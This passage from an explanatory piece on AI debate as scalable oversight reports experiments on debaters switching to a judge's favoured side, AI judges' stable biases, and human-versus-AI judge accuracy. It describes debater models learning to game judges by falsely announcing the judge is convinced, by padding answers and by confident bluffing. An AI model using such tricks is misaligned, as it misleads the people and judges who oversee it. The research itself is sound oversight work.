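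All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed beforehand. Suppose this advantage is worth 100 points on the chess-style rating scale, or 0.58 in log-odds. If both debaters privately hold the same view, a debater gains by switching to the judge's side only if the judge leans that way by more than 0.58. A milder prejudice would leave debaters arguing for what they believe. Practice at arguing the other side could shrink this advantage.

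The experiment does not show whether switching wins debates. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character described to the debaters. It still had stable preferences, picking the same side about 85% of the time when different models debated the same question. One side may have had the better case, but if the preference was the judge's own, a debater could learn it from the verdicts without reading any description.

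### How far AI judges can stand in for people

An AI judge can match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. In an experiment on disputed claims about Covid-19 and the climate, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, ordinary AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges playing humanlike characters 78.5%. These averages don't show whether the people and the models were wrong about the same claims.

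In the 2026 experiment with science and technology questions, debate helped the people who began with a false view, but it slightly entrenched whichever view the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was given a true view and fell when it was given a false one. A single adviser instead weakened the model's assigned view in both cases. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. The people often lacked the facts, whereas the model probably knew them and was wrong because of its instructions.

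Some of the tricks debaters learned probably depend on having an AI judge. A person would probably notice if a debater stopped in the middle of a mathematical solution to announce that the judge is convinced. Length and confident bluffing are more worrying, because people fall for them too. A human judge might also have weaknesses that no AI judge shares, and training against an AI judge would never reveal them.

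The comparison matters less if the judges developers actually use are AIs. Kenton and colleagues think one generation of models may well judge the next, much as in their experiment, though a cruder judge overseeing a far more capable model could fail in other ways. They chose mathematics because its answers are easy to check, and they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones where no clear answer exists.

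An AI judge's agreement with people before the debaters are trained is weak evidence that it can represent them, because training rewards debaters for finding the cases where the judge is wrong. It would be better to show people debates from several stages of training and check whether their verdicts get worse when the AI judge's do.
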